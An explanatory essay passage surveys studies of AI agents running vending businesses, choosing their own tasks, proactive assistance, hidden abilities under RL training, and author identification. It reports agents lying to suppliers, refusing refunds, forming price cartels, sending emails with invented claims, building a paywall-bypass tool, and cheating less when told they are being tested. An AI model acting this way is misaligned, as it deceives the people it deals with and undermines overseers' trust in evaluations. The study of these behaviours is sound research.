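The success of the checklists fits both explanations, not only the one based on tools and procedures. A rule to look up the cost before quoting a price supplies missing information, but it also stops an overly agreeable model from saying yes straight away. Better prompts reduced unwise discounts too, so the model could behave differently without being retrained, whatever had caused them.

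Project Vend can't separate the two causes further, because Anthropic changed the model, tools, prompts and management during the same period, and employees grew tired of asking for deals. Based on the two reports, poor tools and procedures probably explain more of the early losses, while training to be helpful better explains the manager's leniency. A stronger test would put models with different training in charge of the same shop.

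### From generosity to price-fixing

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench comes closer to that test, because it gives many models the same simulated vending machine to run. In the original February 2025 version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that broke down, according to Steel.dev's *Specialized agent benchmark* page.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of Vending-Bench. The model starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its vending machine's location and runs the business for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge it, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. According to the prompt, only the final bank balance counts. In a separate Arena mode, several models run competing machines at the same location.

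The table shows average final balances and the conduct that Andon Labs reported, mostly from its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
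| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing |

The balances show how quickly agents have improved at staying on task. Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35, and Grok 4.7 made about 300 times as much. Even the best score could be much higher, since by one estimate a good strategy would make about $63,000 a year. The order of the lower three models is less certain, because scores vary a lot between runs and Opus 5's lead over Opus 5.5 is smaller than the $2,094 margin Andon Labs gives for Opus 5.

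Most of these models are much less generous than the shopkeeper of 2025. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged roughly that much.

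Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are assistants trained to be helpful, as Sonnet 3.7 was, so this training doesn't make a model give in to people in every setting. In Project Vend, however, Sonnet 3.7 dealt with real colleagues who could argue with it on Slack, and they were harder to ignore than a simulated customer's email. Its instructions also focused less exclusively on profit. Opus 5 may even have been trying to please the writer of its prompt, who said that only the bank balance counted and so seems to have wanted a model that ignores refund requests.

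Reinforcement learning on whole episodes might push models in this direction, since lying to a supplier doesn't lower a reward based on the final result unless the developer includes it in the score. None of these reports tests this explanation. To test it, a developer would have to compare the same model before and after agent training in the same simulated shop.

A model doesn't need to act harshly to score well. GPT-6 Astra made the most money without lying, and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds in the Arena games against Opus 5 and still won. A firm negotiator can compare suppliers and turn down bad offers without inventing a quote from a rival supplier.

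### Models that still give way

Anthropic's models became harsher, then milder. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel in the Arena, less than a year after Sonnet 3.7 was giving away its stock. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) found that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less than earlier versions and showed none of their deception or power-seeking. It also earned less than Opus 4.7, perhaps partly because other agents could take advantage of it. A post by Andon Labs' co-founder, collected on the site Backlist, notes that Anthropic's own report on the model listed weak robustness against adversarial agents as a failing.

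The next month, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a return to the old tactics. Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so it could control the rival's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Claude Fable 5.2, from November, was timid again. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that it came 12th on a vending-machine benchmark. It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. It also recognized the benchmark and recalled details from a paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap, and it took customers' complaints for test questions. The benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and demanding customers, so these suspicions were partly right, but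 they didn't help it make money.

A model that recognizes a test may also behave better in it than elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, in a programming environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt added that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same addition, the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. In vending simulations, recognizing the test could bias the results in either direction. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or it might lie freely because the suppliers aren't real.

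Tests with real businesses avoid this problem. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five online businesses at the end of November 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money by the end of the test.

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
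|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

These figures are weak evidence of whether the models were too soft or too harsh. The rules required easy refunds and banned unsolicited messages to potential customers, which ruled out some of the worst conduct. Few new businesses make a profit in 77 hours, and ranking by profit over such a short time favours the models that spend least. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first after spending an average of $65 per business on advertising and attracting no customers.

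## Choosing tasks and acting without a request

The agents in Project Vend and Vending-Bench had to run a business, but nobody asked them to decide whether it was worth running. Developers nearly always supply the task in post-training, even in reinforcement learning on long tasks, so a model can get a lot of practice at completing tasks and almost none at choosing them. It may need to choose its own task when it has free time and no instructions, or when it works for someone who needs help but hasn't asked for it.

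### A small model that sets its own tasks

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) calls an environment open-ended if it has no fixed end state, time horizon or final objective. An agent in such an environment has to choose its own goals, although its tools and instructions still limit what it can do.

Researchers built an open-ended agent from Qwen3-4B, a small instruction-tuned model. In each run, the model wrote down a task and then worked on it in a loop of planning, running code and observing the result. It could list, read and write files in a folder that also held its own source code. One file served as its long-term memory, and the rest of its record was lost when the run ended. The system prompt encouraged it to be curious and explore.

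The agent reliably followed long, detailed instructions. When asked what the user's next query would be, it found the list of queries in the source code and answered correctly. But it failed on deliberately vague requests, sometimes because it gave up too early and sometimes because it didn't look around enough to work out what the user meant. It also didn't connect the source code with itself. It could answer questions about "the agent" in the files, but not the same questions when they were phrased with "you".

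When no user gave it a task, the agent solved the tasks it set itself very well but chose them badly. Over several runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs to test for perfect or square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in training data.

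The agent also sometimes set itself the same task again in the next run, because it hadn't recorded that it had finished the task or had saved the result without saying what the task was. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to save the task, its actions and the outcome together. When a user asked for something more novel, it adjusted its next task but didn't save the request, so the change didn't last.

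Some of the repetition therefore came from poor memory rather than poor judgment, and the narrow sampling that post-training produces may have added to it. Nachkov and colleagues think the model had probably never been trained to generate tasks, and they propose using reinforcement learning to teach it to do so. Their study can't confirm this explanation, because they described one small model's behaviour without measuring it and didn't compare the model with its base version, which might have chosen the same textbook exercises. The agent also had few better things to do, because its folder contained little besides its own code.

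### Larger models with nothing to do

Larger models can choose more ambitious projects. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) ran six leading models of the time three times each, with the instruction "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each run lasted ten cycles, and the model's note at the end of one cycle opened the next. The models' only tools let them store memories and send messages to a human operator, who gave minimal replies.

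Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. Some models carried out a project, some ran experiments on their own behaviour, and some philosophized about their own nature.

| Model | Project | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
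| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one run, o3 devised its own research project. It first reviewed what it knew about algorithms that imitate how ants find good routes by following each other's scent trails. It then proposed adding a negative scent to mark bad routes, wrote pseudocode, analysed when the method would be stable and planned an experiment. It wrote a program for the experiment but couldn't run it, so it traced the steps by hand and found four bugs. This work was far more coherent than a series of palindrome checkers, but the idea was never tested, so nobody could say whether it was any good.

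In a simpler experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its notes. It concluded that it couldn't predict its specific actions and decided to predict broader categories of action instead.

None of the models produced requests for more capabilities or attempts to keep running after the session ended. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and does not claim that the models are self-aware.

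The setup probably encouraged some of the introspection. The prompt told the models that they were autonomous agents who "exist in cycles", and they had few other subjects to explore without web access or files to work on. Each model's consistency across runs is also less striking because Szeider used low temperatures, between 0 and 0.2 where the paper gives one. Even so, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both ran at a temperature of 0, and only Grok's three runs went in different directions.

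### Copies of a model talking to each other

Models may lose direction faster when they talk only to each other. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 describes conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 that were given open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, they soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then moved on to thanking each other and to spiritual themes, and by the thirtieth turn most pairs were discussing cosmic unity, often with emojis, Sanskrit or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript in 200 such conversations.

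Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reports that it did not deliberately train the models to behave this way. When the models could end the conversation, they ended it after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual phase. The extreme endings therefore depended partly on the models having to keep talking.

Having a task didn't always prevent the drift. In automated safety tests that gave the model a specific task or role, it reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. Something similar happened in Project Vend to the shopkeeper and its manager, two AI agents with sales targets. Anthropic staff sometimes woke to find the two had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". Stronger prompts eventually solved the problem.

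Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that small biases accumulate when two copies of Claude talk to each other. Training Claude to be compassionate, open-minded and curious could give it a slight tendency to bring up spiritual subjects. Each reply builds on the last, so a tendency that would hardly show in an ordinary chat can take over the conversation. This would also explain why models with different training drift towards different endings.

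Anthropic repeated the experiment with 200 conversations per model for Claude Mythos Preview's April 2026 system card. The spiritual endings appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations but in none from the Claude 4.5 generation onward. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations and in under 5% of Mythos Preview's.

The newer models still showed what Anthropic describes as "a lack of directedness in the absence of an external objective". Some pairs began by inventing a small task or question to pursue together but lost track of it within a few turns. Opus 4.6 ended up exchanging single emojis in 57% of conversations, and 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end.

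However, when given an engineering objective, Mythos Preview could investigate, write and test code, and report back over many hours without supervision. It could evidently stay on an assigned task, so the difficulty was choosing its own task and sticking to it. But a 30-turn chat without tools is a harsh test of this, because the two models have to keep talking even if they finish their sonnet by turn ten.

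In a separate test, Claude Opus 4 chose between pairs of tasks and tended to prefer open invitations such as "Do anything you like" to specific assignments. This preference doesn't imply that the model was good at choosing what to do.

### The AI Village

The AI Village, a public experiment, gives models much more to do. AI Digest, a group that tracks AI capabilities, has run it since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and all the agents share a group chat. The organisers usually set a broad goal but sometimes let the agents choose. Claude models wrote the public summaries of each period, so some details may be wrong.

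When the early agents could choose their own tasks, they often chose office work. AI Digest reports that in August 2025 they spent most of a free week documenting "platform bugs" that were probably their own mistakes. Before the next free week, in October, the organisers banned documents, spreadsheets and bug reports. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes a wider range of projects that week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made six pieces of computer-generated art, GPT-5 archived research papers, and o3 struggled to build a bot that would fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day. Claude Opus 4.1 researched online courses for a while, then wrote an ethics framework and a history of the village, which both look like the banned documents.

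The agents still often chose projects about the village itself. In February 2026, the organisers again asked them to pick their own goals and urged them not to "sleep, wait, or monitor". AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) reports that the agents built a timeline of 487 events from the village's past and an operations handbook that grew from 7 sections to more than 45 in a day. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays, mostly on how agents work together. Some agents made tools for community clean-ups instead. The longest-serving agent was retiring that week, which gave the others a reason to look back.

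In July 2026, 22 agents began four months of work on individual goals. Claude Opus 5 had the clearest success. It had been making word puzzles until a person moved it to mathematics, but after that it found its own targets for months. It disproved 481 conjectures and retracted another 15 claims, according to AI Digest.

Mathematics also gave it a clear sign of success, since one counterexample disproves a conjecture. Other agents had goals that were harder to measure, and several just kept producing more. By November, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had published 122,729 pages about animal welfare, and GLM-5.2 had catalogued 81,364 "patterns" of AI wellbeing. When an organiser told Gemini 3.1 Pro that its posts had become repetitive and offered it a week off from posting, it agreed, then spent the rest of the day publishing hundreds of chapters of a thesis. Many other agents had settled into standby or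 a fixed routine.

In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich attributes both overproduction and idleness to the agents' lack of a stable way to tell when they have achieved an open-ended goal. In one session, the agents took a scavenger hunt and, within five minutes, turned it into a plan for buried time capsules, environmental sensors and activities across 24 time zones. Each addition made sense given the previous one, but together they obscured the original idea. In another period, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept promising to make progress and then stopping 80 minutes early. The agents also wrote many records and guides that they rarely went back to.

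Newer models don't necessarily make better use of a broad goal. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) compares two charity fundraisers. The 2025 agents raised about $2,000, while the 2026 agents were more capable in general but raised only $510. The organisers mostly blame a drop in interest from people, who had been the main donors and could no longer join the agents' chat. But the 2026 agents also used their time strangely. They advertised mostly to other AI systems, and GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the village's history for news. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote all but 190 of the 187,460 comments.

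These are field observations, not controlled comparisons. Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the village has only one copy of each model, so a model's habits may come from its accumulated memory instead of its training. Agents also influence one another, and they had some guidance in most of the free weeks. The records are good evidence that capable models can choose their activities badly, but not of how often a fresh copy would do so.

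### Offering help before anyone asks

An assistant can also notice a problem and offer to deal with it before the user asks. Researchers call this proactive assistance and published several benchmarks for it in 2026. These benchmarks test different abilities, so a good score on one doesn't imply a good score on another.

- *ProAgentBench* (2026) uses records of real people's computer activity. The model first decides whether the person needs help at that moment and then works out what kind.
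- *π-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant acts on needs that a user hasn't stated, over 100 multi-turn tasks with five simulated users.
- ProActEval, introduced in *Anticipate and Learn* (2026), has 200 scenarios in which earlier questions make later ones predictable. It measures whether the assistant saves the user effort by covering these in advance, without getting facts wrong.
- HALO-Arena, from *HALO* (2026), covers ten areas of everyday life. The agent has to look up evidence and then decide whether to step in, when, and how far to go.
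- Proactivity-Gym, from *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), also assesses whether users trust the agent and how it divides computing time between current and expected needs.

*π-Bench* found a clear distinction between completing tasks and being proactive. Similarly, in the Mythos Preview results, strong performance on an assigned task didn't carry over to choosing a task.

Proactive models still make many mistakes. *HALO* cites an earlier agent, trained in 2024 to suggest tasks based on people's activity, that reached an F1 score of 66.47%. F1 here penalizes both unwanted offers and missed needs. An agent would score about the same if it offered help ten times, was right six times, and missed two other occasions when the user needed help.

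Whether an offer is worthwhile depends on more than how often the agent guesses right. Suppose there is a probability p that the user wants an action, which would then be worth b points, and that an unwanted action costs h points. Acting is better than waiting when:

p · b > (1 − p) · h

If a reminder gains 4 points when wanted and loses 1 when unwanted, the agent should give it whenever p is above 20%. If a purchase also gains 4 points when wanted but loses 36 when it has to be undone, p has to be above 90%. The same evidence can therefore justify a reminder but not a purchase, a distinction *HALO* also draws. *HALO* adds that a user's need doesn't give the agent permission to act. An agent may be almost certain that its user is out of printer ink and still have no authority to spend the user's money.

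### Inability or restraint

Whether a lack of initiative is a defect depends on the job. An assistant that waits for instructions is easier to supervise, because a person has approved the aim of everything it does. Initiative has caused trouble in the AI Village. Tekofsky reports that Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and others in 2025, most containing invented claims, such as partnerships that didn't exist. Few arrived, mainly because the agents had made up many of the addresses. The organisers then told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. In 2026, Kimi K3 built a tool for getting past paywalls, and staff had to ask it repeatedly to stop.

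Developers also treat some initiative as a fault. According to Towards AI's *TAI #202*, when OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, it counted taking action when the user had only asked a question as low-severity misalignment. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview occasionally did more than engineers had asked, and that some of its changes were hard to notice.

Initiative is most useful in research and other long projects, where nobody can specify every step in advance. An agent that stops whenever its instructions run out can waste a night of computing time, and a researcher who only answers other people's questions will miss some of the best ones. A developer could allow initiative within limits, for example by letting an agent choose its own experiments within a fixed budget but requiring approval to contact strangers or spend money.

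An observer can't easily tell whether an inactive agent is holding back or has run out of ideas. The AI Village used an automatic system to nudge agents that seemed idle. GPT-5.6 Luna received more nudges than any other agent and replied that it was deliberately staying within the limits of its consent and scope, which may have been accurate or just a good excuse. Other agents complained that the system couldn't distinguish monitoring from idling, and the organisers eventually switched it off.

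Experiments with free choice help distinguish restraint from a poor ability to choose tasks, because permission removes much of the reason for restraint. If models had only been waiting for permission, they should have chosen well once they got it. GPT-5 and o3 did start projects immediately in Szeider's study. But Qwen3-4B wrote textbook exercises, pairs of Mythos Preview instances soon abandoned the tasks they had invented, and several agents in the village turned broad goals into ever-longer catalogues. Restraint can't explain these results, because the models did act but used their freedom poorly.

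A developer could test proactive assistance more directly by asking the model what it would do next if it had permission. If the model names a useful step but doesn't take it, changing its instructions may be enough. If it can't name one even with all the relevant information, permission won't help.

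## Telling a missing ability from a hidden one

Asking an idle model what it would do with permission tests for one hidden ability. Four other tests apply more widely. In each, researchers change how they use the model, or slightly change the model itself, and check whether the missing ability appears.

| Change | Sign that the ability was hidden | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sample many answers | Some of the answers are right | A lucky guess can look like ability |
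| Change the prompt or format | The model succeeds with another prompt | The new prompt may give away part of the answer |
| Change the harness | The model succeeds with better memory or tools | The harness may do part of the work |
| Fine-tune briefly | A few examples bring the ability out | The examples may teach it |

If the finished model fails all four, researchers can run the same tests on its base model. If the base model passes, the ability was probably lost in later training. If the base model fails too, the ability was probably untrained. Neither conclusion is certain, because a failure may only mean that nobody took enough samples or found the right prompt.

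### Pass@k

Researchers usually report the results of repeated sampling as pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem has an independent probability p of success, the chance of solving that problem is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's score is the average over its problems. Suppose model A has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while model B always solves the same 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

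| Attempts (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 4 | 34% | 60% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 32 | 97% | 60% |

Model A overtakes model B at nine attempts. B is still the better choice for someone who needs one reliable answer. But A has some ability on every problem, which its 10% score on a single attempt would not show.

Drawing exactly k samples per problem gives a noisy estimate, so researchers draw a larger number, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the chance that a random k of the n samples would include a correct one:

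1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. For example, if one of ten samples is correct, pass@5 is 50%.

### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). On six mathematics benchmarks, the trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

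They also followed Qwen2.5-7B through training on competition mathematics. The table shows its scores on problems left out of the training set.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came afterwards.

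Luck explains few of the base models' successes. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, those it got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had sound reasoning. On a 30-problem competition, the base model solved all 19 problems that the trained model solved, plus four more.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at solving problems its base model could already solve. Distillation, which in their study meant fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

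The base models had no worked examples in their prompts and often gave badly formatted or nonsensical replies, so some of the gain in pass@1 may come from learning to present an answer properly. This handicap makes it more striking that the base models overtook the trained ones.

A fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it within 256 attempts 92% of the time. If training cuts that chance to 0.1%, the figure falls to 23%, although the model can still solve the problem. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. This improved its pass@k slightly but didn't close the gap with the base model, so reduced randomness explains only part of the gap.

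### Why more training can solve fewer problems

Most of these experiments used GRPO, which compares each of a model's attempts at a problem with the average of its attempts. When all the attempts fail, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is most likely on problems just beyond the model's reach, where it most needs to learn.

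If one attempt in eight succeeds, the model does learn, but its pass@256 can barely improve because it is already almost exactly 100%. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that most updates in ordinary RLVR are of this kind and make the model favour certain solutions more strongly without adding to the problems it can solve. In their experiment, continuing from the 5th to the 20th pass through the training data raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

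The narrowing also spreads to problems the model has never solved. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) compared how many training questions a model solved at least once during reinforcement learning with how many the original model solved in the same number of samples. The model being trained was ahead at first but ended up behind. It also gave fewer different answers to the questions it hadn't solved, even though those questions had produced no reward to learn from.

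As a remedy, Song and colleagues added an exploration bonus based on the UCB rule for bandit problems. If an answer has come up N times for a question, its bonus is 1/√N minus a constant. With a constant of 0.5, answers that have come up fewer than four times earn a bonus, and those that have come up more than four times get a penalty. The bonus without the constant helped on training questions but not consistently on new ones. When the constant was included, the models beat ordinary reinforcement learning on nearly every measure up to 32 attempts, though that is too few attempts to show whether they kept the base model's full range.

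### Solving problems the base model could not

Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed. They gave wrong answers a negative reward, which made the model's usual mistakes less likely and left more probability for other answers. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on the harder benchmarks. They also found that during ordinary RLVR, some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more problems became unsolvable.

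Chen and colleagues then built a method that concentrates training on problems with few or no successes. It raised pass@256 on a 2025 mathematics competition from 53.3% to 63.3%, but the competition had only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to three of them. On the other three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by at most 0.4 points. These results suggest that training needn't shrink the range of problems a model can solve, but they are weaker evidence that training can expand that range much.

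Cai and colleagues report a larger expansion. Their method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. But each of their three rounds of training began with a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what the model being trained could solve. Reinforcement learning then made the new methods more reliable. The result shows that a model can solve problems beyond its old limit with a little outside help, but not that it would have found the same solutions alone.

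Cai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended a model's range. The extra passes in Chen and colleagues' experiment narrowed it, so training length can't be the whole explanation. The choice of problems and the pressure to keep answers varied probably matter more. The crossover Yue and colleagues found is therefore a common result of ordinary RLVR, not a limit on all reinforcement learning.

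### A base model that proved nothing

Theorem proving looks like a good place to find an ability that reinforcement learning created. A computer checks every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, so a model can't get credit for guessing the final answer. Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, tested the base model of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and the version trained with reinforcement learning on 244 theorems from miniF2F, a high-school-level benchmark.

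| Attempts per theorem | Base model | Trained model | Trained model with varied openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 38 | 55 |
| 32 | 0 | 42 | 58 |
| 64 | 0 | 42 | 60 |

The base model proved no theorems, and 58.8% of its outputs contained "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The trained model stopped improving after 32 attempts. For about half of the theorems, it began all 64 attempts with the same kind of step. When Burton supplied a range of openings, the trained model proved up to 60 theorems. Burton concludes that reinforcement learning both created the ability to write proofs and narrowed it.

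The claim about narrowing holds up better than the claim about creation. Xin, Ren and colleagues (*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, 2024) had already tested the same base model with three example proofs in the prompt, and the model proved 29.7% of the theorems within 128 attempts. Three examples can't teach Lean to a model that has never learned it, and DeepSeek had included Lean in the base model's pretraining. The ability was therefore hidden, and Burton's prompt, which contained no examples, didn't bring it out even with more samples.

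DeepSeek had also trained the model with supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The table shows how many theorems each version proved within 128 attempts, according to Xin and colleagues.

| Version | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Base model, with three examples | 29.7% |
| After SFT | 50.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51.6% |

SFT accounts for nearly all of the improvement at 128 attempts, so comparing the base model with the final one doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Xin and colleagues report that reinforcement learning helped at every number of attempts they tried. This is a small exception to the crossover in ordinary mathematics, although they compared against the SFT model, not the base model.

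Even the trained model did much worse in Burton's tests, proving 17.2% of the theorems in 64 attempts. Burton used a lower temperature than DeepSeek and allowed half as many tokens per attempt. These settings may have contributed to the low score and the early plateau. Still, varied openings helped in all three repeated runs at 16 attempts, so the model could prove theorems it missed by default.

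### Help from a harness or a few examples

A better harness can also reveal what a model can do, but it may contribute some of the ability. Xin and colleagues built a search system around their trained prover. When Lean found an error, the system kept the part of the proof before the error, added Lean's description of what remained to be proved, and had the model continue from there. It also steered the model towards parts of the proof it hadn't tried. This raised the best score on miniF2F from 60.2% to 63.5%. The model had help from search and feedback in finding the extra proofs, so they don't show what it could do alone.

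The ARC-AGI-3 results are clearer evidence of a hidden ability, because carrying over the model's own reasoning from one move to the next gave it no new information about the games. To check how much a harness contributes, researchers can run a weaker model in it. If the weaker model does almost as well as the stronger one, most of the performance probably comes from the harness.

It is hard to tell whether brief fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it. The few updates that restored steerability in the one-sided models probably revealed an ability the models already had. Cai and colleagues also used few examples, but they chose them because the model couldn't solve those problems reliably, and the examples contained the missing reasoning.

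One check is to use the same examples to fine-tune a similar model that never had the ability. If the assistant needs far fewer examples to reach the same level, it probably had the ability already. Another is to test the fine-tuned assistant on problems that differ from the examples, since a model that has only learned the examples shouldn't improve much on other problems.

### Identifying an author

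Some people who work with base models think assistant training hides abilities that nobody intended to remove. Their best-known example is identifying the author of an anonymous text. *Truesight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the next words of a text depend heavily on who is writing it. A model that learns to predict text therefore also learns to infer things about the author.

Users of GPT-4's base model reported that it could name them from their drafts. In one informal test, it gave about 92% probability to the correct author, a well-known blogger, for one online comment, but only 6% to the correct author for another. The chat version tended to suggest famous AI researchers instead. These reports are anecdotal and cover only a few texts, mostly by people who had written a lot online, and users are more likely to share a striking success than a failure.

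Finished assistants can do this too. The journalist Kelsey Piper reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the most likely author of a 125-word passage. ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different writer.

*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports a controlled test using 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, written by 3,342 reviewers and never made public. The researchers gave each model one review, without internet access or a list of candidates, and asked who had written it. 一水 (2026) gives the results for five assistants in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*.

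| Model | Developer | Reviewer correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 5.4% |

Fable 5.2 did about as well on 398 private reviews from other conferences, naming 56% of the authors. Assistant training evidently doesn't have to remove this ability or stop a model from showing it.

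The study doesn't show whether the base models would have done better, because it tested only finished assistants. Models did better with writers who probably appeared more often in their pretraining data, and when they reasoned for longer, a skill that post-training develops. A review's subject, and not only its style, may reveal its author, since reviewers tend to work on the topics they review.

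### When the question hides the answer

Testing a base model with a direct question can be misleading. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) asked models whether the same person had written two pieces of code. Llama 3 8B scored only about 5% because it answered "not sure" most of the time, while its instruction-tuned version did far better and came third among the models tested. Random yes-or-no guesses would score about 50% if the two answers were equally common. The base model's low score therefore reflects how seldom it gave a usable answer and doesn't measure how well it could compare authors.

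Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, avoid the question. They have a model rewrite two texts in a neutral style. They then show a model the neutral and original versions of the first text, followed by the neutral version of the second, and measure how much probability it gives to the second text's original wording. If the same person wrote both texts, the first should make the second easier to predict.

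This worked much better than prompting models of similar size to judge whether two texts had the same author. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method also picked the right author from a list of candidates 70% to 89% of the time on three collections of fiction. A model's probabilities can evidently contain information that its answers don't show. But the method also gives the model an example of the author's style in a useful form, so avoiding a direct question isn't the only reason for the improvement.

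### Testing base models for dangerous abilities

Whether post-training hides abilities also matters for safety. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as planning cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons, but may test only post-trained versions. Some safety researchers argue that developers should test base models too, because training a model not to show an ability doesn't necessarily remove it. Training could even strengthen an ability while hiding it. A chess program rewarded for close games but penalized for winning would have to become good at chess, even though it would lose every game.

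Others reply that this rarely describes real post-training. Developers want their models to be good at programming and long tasks, so they train these abilities instead of suppressing them. Many of the most serious risks depend on the same abilities. Even with a good prompt, a base model would probably do worse on such tasks than a post-trained one. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-4's base model performed poorly as an agent.

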